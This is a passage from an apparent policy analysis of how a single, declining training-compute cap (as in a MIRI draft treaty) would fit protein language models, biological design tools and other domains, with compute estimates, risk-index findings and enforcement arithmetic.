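and the newer one took 1.26 × 10^22, about three times as much. The 600-million-parameter version, which rivals the three-billion-parameter ESM-2, took about 1.2 times as much compute as its older counterpart. EvolutionaryScale deliberately trained both small versions for longer than the most compute-efficient length, to give users models that are cheaper to run.

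The largest claimed reduction in GPU time comes from researchers at Genentech. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a model trained in 24 GPU-hours. It predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a three-billion-parameter ESM model that had taken more than 15,000 times as many GPU-hours. Faster chips may explain some of that ratio, but even an H100 at full speed performs only 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. The ESM-2 of that size took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the reduction in FLOP would still be more than 200-fold. The baseline is again a model larger than this task seems to need.

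### Why perplexity makes savings look large

A yearly rate could also be calculated from perplexity, which every protein language model has. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reports that a model with 35 million parameters reached a perplexity comparable to that of the largest ESM-2 after a single pass through its data. Even if that pass had covered a trillion tokens, the run would have taken 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/370 of the compute used to train the largest ESM-2.

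Such a large gain is hard to reconcile with other results. NVIDIA retrained ESM-2 at several sizes and scored every version on the same validation set. Perplexity fell from 10.26 with 8 million parameters to 7.14 with 650 million and 6.42 with 3 billion (*Pre-training ESM-2*). By that pattern, a 35-million-parameter model should have much higher perplexity than the largest one. The most likely explanation is a difference in test data. As arogozhnikov points out about AMPLIFY, how models rank by perplexity depends heavily on how closely the test proteins resemble each model's training proteins.

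The effect of a small difference in test data can be calculated. Cheng and colleagues found that the loss of models like ESM-2 falls very slowly with compute:

loss ∝ C^−0.034

NVIDIA's figures give a similar exponent, about −0.038. To lower the loss by a fraction x through compute alone, a developer must multiply C by (1 − x)^(−1/0.034), which is 4.5 for a 5% reduction. If one model's loss is 5% lower only because the test proteins resemble its training data, a researcher who converts the difference into compute will find a 4.5-fold efficiency gain that doesn't exist.

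### Structure predictors and weather models

For structure predictors, the main difficulty is deciding what to count. ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026) released in May 2026, leads standard tests of how proteins bind to each other and to antibodies. Biohub trained it on top of the six-billion-parameter ESM C, whose parameters were kept fixed. Training that ESM C model had already taken 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Biohub's *ESMC 600M*. AlphaFold 2 instead gets its evolutionary information from alignments, as *Protein structure prediction via deep learning* explains. Comparing only the final training runs would leave out most of what ESMFold2 depends on. ESMFold2 also learned from AlphaFold's predicted structures, so it benefits from AlphaFold's training.

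Teran reports that RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool from December 2025, is about ten times faster than its predecessor. That presumably refers to the time needed to run the tool, so it isn't evidence that training took less compute.

Algorithmic progress should be easier to measure in weather forecasting. The historical record grows by only one year each year, so improvements in the data are less likely to be mistaken for improvements in algorithms. A researcher could take GraphCast's five-day forecast error for a year that none of the models trained on, and count the training FLOP each later model needed to match it. A saving in GPU-days could not replace that count, and neither could the fact that AI forecasts take less compute to run than conventional simulations.

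### What it would take to measure an annual rate

The table converts the protein comparisons into annual factors, using the published compute figures where they exist.

| Older model | Newer model | Test | Change in training compute | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtBERT (2021) | ESM2-150M (2022) | ProteinGym | 6.7 times less | 6.7 |
| ProtBERT (2021) | ProtModernBERT (2026) | ProteinGym | 10 times less | 1.6 |
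| ESM2-150M (2022) | ProtModernBERT (2026) | ProteinGym, at ProtBERT's level | 1.6 times less | 1.1 |
| ESM-2, 15 billion (2022) | AMPLIFY-350M (2024) | Several tasks | 17 times less | 4.1 |
| ESM-2, 650 million (2022) | ESM C, 300 million (2024) | Contact precision | 3 times more | 0.6 |

This evidence does not support any single annual rate for biological models. The implied factors run from 0.6 to 6.7, depending mostly on which older model is the baseline. Averaging them would not help, because they measure different things. The language-model factor of 3 lies within the range, but the range is so wide that most other plausible values do too.

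A usable measurement would not be expensive. Spinner and colleagues have already kept the method fixed and varied the year of the data. To measure the effect of the method, researchers could train the designs of ProtBERT, ESM-2, AMPLIFY and ProtModernBERT on the same sequences, each at four levels of compute, and record how much compute each design needs to reach a given ProteinGym score and a given contact precision. Repeating the runs with an older and a newer dataset would separate the contribution of data, and the four compute levels would show whether the gains grow with scale, as some do in language models.

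That makes 32 runs. If the largest took 10^21 FLOP, each would need at most about 700 hours on one H100 at 40% of full speed. At the $2.60 per GPU-hour reported for the Stratego program, the experiment would cost less than $60,000.

The oldest design would have to be able to reach the target, or the saving would again be infinite. Models that use alignments or known structures would need a separate comparison, with the compute behind any borrowed model or predicted structure added to the total. The same approach could be used for structure predictors, tested on proteins whose structures became public only after all the models had finished training. Four designs from about five years would still give only a rough rate, but it would at least measure the compute needed for a fixed performance.

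## How much compute biological tools of concern need

Even an accurate annual rate would be little help in setting a cap if the biological models that worry security experts already take far less compute than the cap allows. Biological design tools are AI models that scientists use to design proteins, genomes and other biological molecules. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation by the research institute RAND Europe, developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open data, so hardware controls often miss them. It is fairly easy to check how much compute the small tools take but much harder to establish whether they are dangerous, and experts disagree about the danger.

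Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models mainly help non-experts. Because these models can explain, plan and troubleshoot, more people might manage an attack that only experts could carry out today. Biological design tools mainly help people who are already experts, and could let them cause worse harm than was possible before. Strong language models take more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so a cap at that level directly limits how much they can help novices. It limits what experts can do with design tools only if those tools need similar amounts of compute.

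### Training compute of named models

Under the MIRI draft, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP and the ban at 10^24. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences once their training compute reached 10^23 FLOP.

ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, comes in three sizes. It handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together, so a user can specify part of each and let the model fill in the rest. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao et al., 2024) gives the training compute of the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters, as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) attributes the same figure to the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. If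 the second paper is right, the smallest model is above the proposed ban's compute threshold.

The figure can't be right for a model of that size. The training data contained 771 billion unique tokens, so one pass through them would take

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through the data to use 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same rule, the largest model made about 2.4 passes. If EvolutionaryScale trained the other two for no more passes than that, they used at most 1.5 × 10^22 and 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

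Other large biological models used similar amounts of training compute to the largest ESM3. Epoch AI puts xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers trained it on 768 A100s for more than five months. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. With one token per base pair, the rule gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the level of the proposed ban.

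Structure predictors take much less. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, which could have performed at most 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source predictor with 130 million parameters, took four weeks to train on eight V100 chips. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) puts RoseTTAFold's training compute at no more than 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP. But that figure implies a top speed of about 31 trillion operations a second for each chip, a quarter of the V100's full rated speed. At the full rated speed and the same utilization, the limit would be 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

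Adapting an existing model can take even less. *Improving antibody language models with native pairing* describes how researchers retrained the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on antibody sequences, using eight A100s for about a week. They processed 256 sequences of at most 320 tokens at each of 150,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens in total:

6 × (6.5 × 10^8) × (1.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1% of the 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP that Meta used to train ESM-2. The researchers avoided the larger versions of ESM-2 partly because their dataset was small, and they stopped training early when the model began to overfit. An antibody model like this is a medical research tool and no cause for alarm, but it shows how little compute a laboratory needs to specialise a model.

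| Model | Used for | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA sequences | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Protein design | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | 10^22 and 10^23 |
| ESM C, 6 billion parameters | Protein sequences | 2.4 × 10^23 | 10^22 and 10^23 |
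| ESM3, 7 billion parameters | Protein design | At most 7.6 × 10^22 | Probably 10^22 |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | Protein design | At most 1.5 × 10^22 | Possibly 10^22 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | At most 7.5 × 10^21 | None |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters, adapted to antibodies | Antibody sequences | 4.0 × 10^21, including Meta's training | None |
| RoseTTAFold | Protein structure | At most 1.5 × 10^21 | None |

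Some useful biological models fall far below the proposed ban, and some of those also fall below the monitoring threshold. The largest and most general ones do not, and their size seems to help them. Hayes and colleagues trained all three sizes of ESM3 further on design tasks, and the larger models improved more and were better at the hardest tasks. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would therefore hold back some biological design, mainly work by the few developers who train very large models.

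### A risk index of more than a thousand tools

The broadest attempt to grade biological tools by level of concern seems to be the Global Risk Index, by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Chan and colleagues report that its researchers found 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Zakaria's slides put the total at 1,131, with 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from targeted searches. The researchers narrowed these to 367 that might have leading capabilities, then picked 57 of those to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities that could be misused.

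They then graded each of the 57 tools on how much its capabilities could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was, and combined the grades into one score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were Red, meaning high concern. Some of the 13 can predict how a pathogen might change to escape immunity. Another 15 were Amber, meaning they should get case-by-case review, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

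Many of the worrying tools are easy to get. According to Chan and colleagues, eight of the 13 are fully open source, and 47 of the 57 have at least one open-source component. The index's researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, so developers don't seem to restrict the more dangerous tools more tightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

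These shares apply to a hand-picked group of leading tools, so they don't show that nearly a quarter of all 1,107 are dangerous. A Red grade is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to an attack, not evidence that anyone has used it for one. The list is going out of date quickly, because developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. RAND is building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear.

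Nobody outside the project can check whether concern rises with training compute, because compute is not among the grading criteria on Zakaria's slides and the index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, take the omission of names to be deliberate, since a list could guide people who want to misuse the tools. They tried to approximate the list for protein engineering, the category with the most tools in need of action, from Epoch AI's data. The result is a poor substitute because it leaves out ESM-2 and ESM3, which Epoch AI classes as general-purpose, and ProteinMPNN, an influential design tool that is not in the data.

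A tool's grade is probably only loosely connected to its training compute, partly because the grade takes availability into account, and developers decide what to release. Anyone can download the smallest ESM3, but Qureshi and colleagues report that the two larger versions are available only through an online service with safety filters. However, the developers removed data on viruses from the small version's training set, according to *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Both decisions affect the risk but have little to do with compute. Large models can also be open. EvolutionaryScale has released the six-billion-parameter ESM C for download, although its training took more than 20 times the compute at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring.

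RAND could publish the range of training compute within each grade, which would largely answer the question without naming any tool, even if some of the figures were rough estimates.

### The case against compute controls

Moulange and colleagues argued in 2023 that compute controls are poorly suited to most biological design tools. They accept that such controls might work for the largest language models, because only a few companies can afford to train one and a regulator would not have to restrict anyone else.

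RoseTTAFold, by contrast, needed eight chips and about $10,000 of computing at 2023 cloud prices. Even the higher estimate of its compute is less than a six-hundredth of the MIRI ban threshold and less than a sixth of the monitoring threshold. Academic groups and start-ups around the world build similar tools, so a regulator would have to track far more developers, and many countries would need matching rules. These developers also tend to publish their finished models, after which users can remove any safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

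A regulator could lower the threshold enough to cover RoseTTAFold, but a single H100 at full speed can do that much computation in four to 18 days. Such a threshold would also cover much harmless research. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that biological tools differ in risk and that many are defensive or purely analytic. A regulator can't identify these from a FLOP count. Moulange and colleagues add that experts had not yet agreed on which properties make a tool dangerous, so it would be hard to write a better definition into law.

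They prefer other measures, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, controlling who can use them, screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing laboratory equipment. They accept that some of their proposals don't work for models whose parameters are already public.

Restricting data may work better than restricting compute, since many biological models seem to be limited more by data. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026), a researcher named Guerra proposes large public projects to produce the data that medicine needs, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. Tiered access would slow some research, but it would apply equally to models trained on eight chips or thousands.

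However, to show that a compute cap misses real threats, critics need an example of a dangerous tool that takes little compute to train. Moulange and colleagues use RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to show how little compute a leading tool can need, but they don't claim that it is especially dangerous. The 13 Red tools probably include some that meet both conditions, since a set of leading tools from 24 countries is unlikely to consist mainly of models as large as Evo 2, but this is an inference. Moulange and colleagues' case is also weaker for the largest models than it was in 2023, because ESM3 and Evo 2 have come out since then, and both have versions that exceed 10^24 FLOP.

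### Whether the tools are dangerous now

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. It found the biological tools brittle. For example, AlphaFold's predicted structures work less well than experimental ones for drug discovery, partly because the model can't account for conditions such as acidity and temperature. Peppin and colleagues see little reason to expect the tools to work better for an attacker than they do in medicine, where many skilled people are trying to make them work.

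Peppin and colleagues also stress that design is only one step in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and has to make, test and release whatever the design describes. Studies that measure only what a model knows or can design reveal little about these other steps, so Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study the whole process. They still recommend that researchers pay more attention to AI built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a class.

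Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can raise the risk without helping at every step. They judge that ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at each step. The chance of completing all seven is

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

If a tool raises the chance to 75% at four of them, the total becomes

0.75^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 4.0%

which is five times higher. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a tool must solve the whole problem before it matters. It is less persuasive if one of the untouched steps is nearly impossible, because five times a tiny chance is still tiny. Qureshi and colleagues also acknowledge that their ratings of the steps are subjective. Two of the four are building and weaponising, which are largely physical tasks, and it is not obvious how much a protein model would help with them.

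Experiments since then have mostly tested language models, and their results depend on whether the tasks are physical. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it helped them make modest progress on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study using eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a test of specialised questions about problems in virology laboratories, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%.

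Language models have improved much since mid-2025, so the disappointing laboratory result may already be out of date. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that existing models can already guide a motivated user. There is some evidence that people are trying. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. But all of this concerns general-purpose models, which a compute cap can cover.

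Much less is known about biological models. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues listed the most worrying capabilities such models could have. They found that only one, designing viral variants that escape immunity, had been fully achieved and confirmed by experiment. They knew of no published outside assessment of the security risks of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

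The strongest recent evidence of what these models can do comes from the Evo family. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers used Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, but a working genome is much harder to design than a single protein. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. A later study found that this precaution is not enough on its own, though the worrying ability the study demonstrated was modest.

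Other evidence suggests slower progress. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirming it by experiment. They also cite research showing that Evo 2's sequences lack some of the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) described progress in biological tools in early 2026 as steady and incremental.

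The conclusion that biological design tools pose no immediate risk is still defensible, but largely because so few people have published tests that could overturn it. The same conclusion about language models now looks too confident.

AI agents, which are language models that plan and operate other software, may soon make it hard to assess language models and biological tools separately. Axios reports that RAND researchers are studying how agents could reduce the expertise that biological work requires. Chan and colleagues report that Claude has already designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) without human direction, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. When an agent runs a small design tool, the language model supplies much of the skill. A compute cap could hold back the language model and so limit how many people can use the tool. It would do little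 about state weapons programmes and skilled laboratories, which Moulange and colleagues expect to be the first to misuse these tools, because they already have the expertise.

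## What one falling cap does to each domain

If one cap falls at the same rate for every domain, it becomes stricter where methods improve slowly and looser where they improve quickly. After a few years the differences are very large, even between domains whose rates of improvement look similar.

### Five years under one schedule

If a cap starts at C FLOP and falls by a factor of d each year, the strongest model anyone may train after t years matches one trained at the start with

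C × (g/d)^t

Heim and Koessler use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A cap set in FLOP therefore limits effective compute by an amount that depends on g, the domain's annual efficiency factor. If g differs between domains, no single rate of decline in the cap can keep the effective limit constant in all of them.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP that falls to a third of its previous value each year reaches 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. If the training efficiency of language models improves by a factor of 2.7 a year, their effective limit falls to (2.7/3)^5, or about 0.6 of its starting value. For image recognition, at 1.7 a year, it falls to about 0.06. In a game where efficiency improves eightfold every year, it rises 135-fold, so developers could legally match a program that would have taken 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

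The table gives the effective limit after five years, as a multiple of its starting value, for three decline rates.

| Domain and assumed annual efficiency factor | d = 1.7 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, older estimate (2.7) | 10 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Language models, Epoch AI's best guess (10) | 7,000 | 410 | 1 |
| Image recognition (1.7) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| A game soon after a first success (8) | 2,300 | 135 | 0.3 |
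| Protein models, ProtBERT to ProtModernBERT (1.6) | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Legal limit in year five (FLOP) | 7.0 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^19 |

These figures are illustrations, because researchers measured the rates in different ways and at very different scales, and some of the rates probably won't last. The factor of 8 is the least likely to last, because it comes from a single year of progress in Go. Hernandez and Brown imagined a case where Go improved only threefold over the five years after that one. Then the effective limit for Go after five years under d = 3 would be about 0.08 of its starting value, or about 1/1,700 of the table's figure.

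The two rows for language models are almost as far apart. They differ by a factor of about 700 under d = 3, so a regulator who cared only about language models still wouldn't know whether the cap was tightening or loosening.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* separates catch-up by later developers from frontier progress, the gains better algorithms bring to the best models. Catch-up can be faster, partly because followers know the goal is reachable. The MIRI cap would start below the compute of many existing models, so developers under it would mostly be catching up. That favours a decline rate closer to 10 than to 3, at least until legal models match the best released ones. But at d = 10 the cap would fall to 10^19 FLOP in five years, which one H100 at half its rated speed performs in under six hours.

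The same multiple can also have very different effects on capability. Cheng and colleagues found that the loss of protein language models falls with training compute only as C^−0.034. Cutting the effective limit to 0.04 of its starting value would raise that loss by about 11%, and it might not lower ProteinGym scores at all, since these tend to level off in larger models. A stricter cap therefore need not make models much worse in a domain where data are the main constraint.

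Nor does a falling limit matter until it reaches the runs that people want to do. In year five, the limit of 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP would still be about 20 times what an established method needs for 80% accuracy on ImageNet. If a tool takes K FLOP today, it stays legal for

t = ln(C/K) / ln(d/g)

years, provided that K is below C and d is larger than g. AlphaFold 2 took at most 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP. With no improvement in methods, a cap falling to a third each year would leave an equivalent model legal for at least four and a half years. With methods improving by 1.7 a year, it would stay legal for more than eight and a half.

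### A wrong rate and a wrong starting level

The same formula shows how long a falling cap takes to reach the training requirement of a dangerous tool that started below it. Suppose the tool needs 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the starting cap, and the cap falls to a third of its level each year. If the tool's requirement never changes, the cap reaches it in about 8.4 years. If the requirement halves every year, the gap narrows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and the cap takes about 23 years. If the requirement also falls to a third every year, the cap never reaches it.

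Even the 23-year figure is too generous, because nobody could enforce the cap by then. Both the cap and the tool's requirement would have fallen to about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 at half speed performs in 0.03 seconds.

The main mistake in this example is the starting level, which a better decline rate can't correct in any useful time. A cap that starts 100 times too high has its full error from the first day, but a single cut fixes it. An error in the decline rate does no harm at first, but it compounds and returns after every one-off correction unless the rate changes too. A sudden sevenfold advance in methods creates a new level error, leaving the cap seven times too high until somebody cuts it.

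If a regulator started the cap at 10^20 FLOP, one H100 at half speed would reach it in about 2.3 days. That cap would be 100 times lower than the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which MIRI chose partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident.

Inspectors would struggle well before a cap fell that low, because they have to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would reach a single chip in two and a half years if it fell threefold a year, and in just over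 14 months if it fell tenfold a year.

The right starting level is unknown for general-purpose models too. MIRI calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. It also expects the agreement to take effect only after a year or two. That delay alone would make the cap 3 to 9 times looser than when the drafters chose it if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 10 to 100 times looser if it improves tenfold a year.

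MIRI describes a second gamble, on the monitoring threshold. Inspectors would allow training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only approved methods, nearly all of them older than the agreement. Smaller runs would not be monitored, so a developer could break the research rules and use newer methods. The ban threshold is 100 times higher than the monitoring threshold. If efficiency improved threefold a year, an unmonitored run with new methods would match the largest approved run with old methods after 4.2 years. If it improved tenfold a year, that would take two years. The monitoring threshold may therefore have to fall even if the ban threshold doesn't.

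Lowering either threshold affects only future training. The draft lets people keep using models made before the agreement, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the number of these larger models at 50 to 100 in mid-2025, and many are freely downloadable. According to *The Closing Window*, the parameters of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and governments could probably never verify that every copy of a model was gone. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

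The same goes for anything that developers train legally while the cap is too high for its domain. In the 23-year example, they would have all that time to train and publish the dangerous tool, and banning further copies afterwards would achieve little. A cap that starts too low is easier to correct, because the authority can raise it later. If the danger is serious, this is a good reason to err on the low side at the start, though it doesn't make a limit of 10^20 FLOP enforceable.

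### Whether a falling cap slows the progress it tracks

So far g has been fixed, but some gains in language models are larger in larger training runs, and a falling cap pushes developers towards smaller runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply an annual efficiency factor of about 2.1 at 10^22 FLOP and 1.3 at 10^16. If the factor rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 2.4 at 10^24 FLOP and 1.8 at 10^20.

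A cap that followed this shrinking rate would take about 12.6 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^20 FLOP. A cap that kept its initial rate would take 10.7 years, and by year 12.6 it would be five times lower than necessary. That error is small compared with the disagreement over whether language models become 2.7 or 10 times more efficient each year.

A cap could also slow research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage appears only at large scale is hard to discover without large runs. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If a cap does slow research, a decline rate based on the years before the cap would be too fast for the years after it.

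*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that compute limits algorithmic innovation much less. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used for their published experiments. About half would have been possible even if each research project had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year would take more than nine years to get that low. It would also limit each run separately, whereas Barnett's hypothetical limit covers all of a project's runs together.

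Barnett's estimate that half of the 36 innovations would have fitted under the GPT-2 limit probably overstates how many useful ideas could be developed under a cap. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no FLOP to develop, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently on the hardware. They save time and money but leave the number of operations roughly unchanged, so they do little to weaken a FLOP cap. If Barnett's half includes them, only about a third of the others would have fitted under the limit. His figures also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. The compute used to develop new innovations has been growing 2.5-fold a year. He projects that by 2028 the median for those that need substantial compute will be 10^24 FLOP, high enough for a cap to slow some of the work.

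Still, the most valuable innovation on the list was one of those that needed little compute, which counts against the view that a cap would stop progress. Barnett adds that scarcity could push researchers towards methods that help small models in particular. The annual efficiency factor at small scales might then rise after a cap. Epoch AI notes that language models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data are the likelier explanation.

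*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes an extreme form of the opposite view. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. But a cap on single runs still lets developers do more runs below it, so total research compute could keep growing. Nobody has observed AI research under a compute cap, so an authority would do better to remeasure progress every year or two than to set a long schedule for lowering the cap based on the historical rate.

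### Methods that spread between domains

A domain's rate of efficiency gains also depends on techniques from other domains. The transformer began in machine translation and now underlies protein models and image generators. Diffusion, the technique of turning random noise step by step into a finished picture, spread from image generation to protein design tools such as RFdiffusion. AMPLIFY and ProtModernBERT likewise use components from recent text models.

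Gains that a field borrows from other fields tend to arrive all at once. For example, a field's own methods might cut its compute requirement by a factor of only 1.1 a year, until in the third year of a cap it imports a technique that cuts the requirement sevenfold. Over five years the requirement would fall about 11-fold, an average factor of 1.6 a year. If a regulator had lowered the cap at the measured rate of 1.1, the cap would have kept pace with the requirement for two years and then been seven times too high. A low measured rate is therefore poor evidence that a field will stay slow, especially if the field has not yet tried methods that work well elsewhere.

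Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for predicting when AI might transform the economy, starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that algorithmic efficiency for images grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.4 powers of ten. It then applies a "domain transfer multiplier", because progress towards transformative AI may be faster or slower than progress in computer vision. If the multiplier scales the powers of ten, a value of 0.5 turns the factor of 2.5 into 1.6, and a value of 2 turns it into 6.3. These two results span most of the range found for protein models. Anyone who applies the language rate to biology implicitly assumes a multiplier of 1, without a measurement to support it.

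Spillover also complicates the MIRI draft's plan to restrict research on general-purpose training while encouraging work on applications. Even if the restrictions worked well enough for the cap to stay fixed, protein models improving by a factor of 1.6 a year would gain a factor of 10 in five years. They might gain less, because new advances in text models would no longer be available to them. A better training method invented for proteins might also work for language, in which case the permitted research would weaken the cap on language models, its main target.

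### The case for one cap

The best argument for a single cap is that it doesn't need to fit every domain. The MIRI draft aims to prevent superintelligence, which its drafters expect to come from general-purpose systems. On that view, the cap should fall in line with efficiency gains in language models, and any effects on image or protein models are side effects. The argument assumes that the catastrophic danger lies in general-purpose models, not small specialised tools, and that the side effects are tolerable. The second assumption is plausible for the first few years because most image, game and protein runs are far below 10^24 FLOP.

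A single cap also has the advantage of simplicity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also builds its treaty around one worldwide limit. Scher and colleagues compare their thresholds to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and argue that a number prevents disputes over how to interpret a vaguer rule. With a single cap, an inspector who knows how many operations a training run used doesn't have to decide what kind of model it produced.

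This argument holds only if checking a model's type would be expensive or contentious enough to outweigh the single cap's poor fit. The comparison with nuclear tests is also weaker than it looks, because a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974, whereas a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model almost every year. The level of a compute cap therefore has to be reconsidered repeatedly, and rivals can argue over that as easily as over definitions.

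Supporters can also say that a single cap stops developers from evading it by mislabeling a model. If protein models had a higher limit, a developer could mix large amounts of text into a "protein" model and train a general-purpose system under that limit. This argument assumes that inspectors couldn't tell the difference. Under the MIRI draft they often could, because developers must hand over all their code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Smaller runs aren't inspected, but no limit applies to them. Real hybrids would be harder to classify. Heim and Koessler distinguish tools built for one biological task from multi-use language models trained heavily on biological sequences, and a developer could design a model that falls between the two.

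### The case against it

Critics can object that a single cap holds back domains where algorithmic efficiency improves slowly, with no gain in safety. This matters only if the cap is low enough to restrict runs that people want to do, and if extra compute would be useful in that domain. Both are true of some large biological models, such as the largest version of ESM3. The objection is weaker where better laboratory data would help more than a bigger run. It also assumes that the models are harmless, which slow improvement doesn't show.

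The other objection is that a cap misses small dangerous tools. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. If the compute needed to train a tool starts at a hundredth of the cap and halves every year, a cap that falls to a third of its level each year takes more than 11 years to reach it. The objection holds only if such a tool is dangerous without a powerful general-purpose model to operate it, and the evidence for that is still mostly indirect.

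Even if that premise is true, biology doesn't necessarily need its own lower cap. Heim and Koessler suggest two tests for a threshold in a specialised domain: whether risk rises reliably with training compute, and whether the number of developers above the threshold is small enough to supervise. They are unsure whether biological tools pass the first test, and a threshold low enough to catch small tools would probably fail the second. The danger from small tools is therefore a reason to add controls that don't depend on compute, but not to drop the cap on general-purpose models.

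In biology, the cap could be too strict and too loose at once, banning large, useful models while allowing small, dangerous ones. No rate of decline would solve this, because a slower decline would keep the small models legal for longer, and a faster one would ban more of the large models long before it reached the small ones.

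## Separate thresholds and exemptions for different domains

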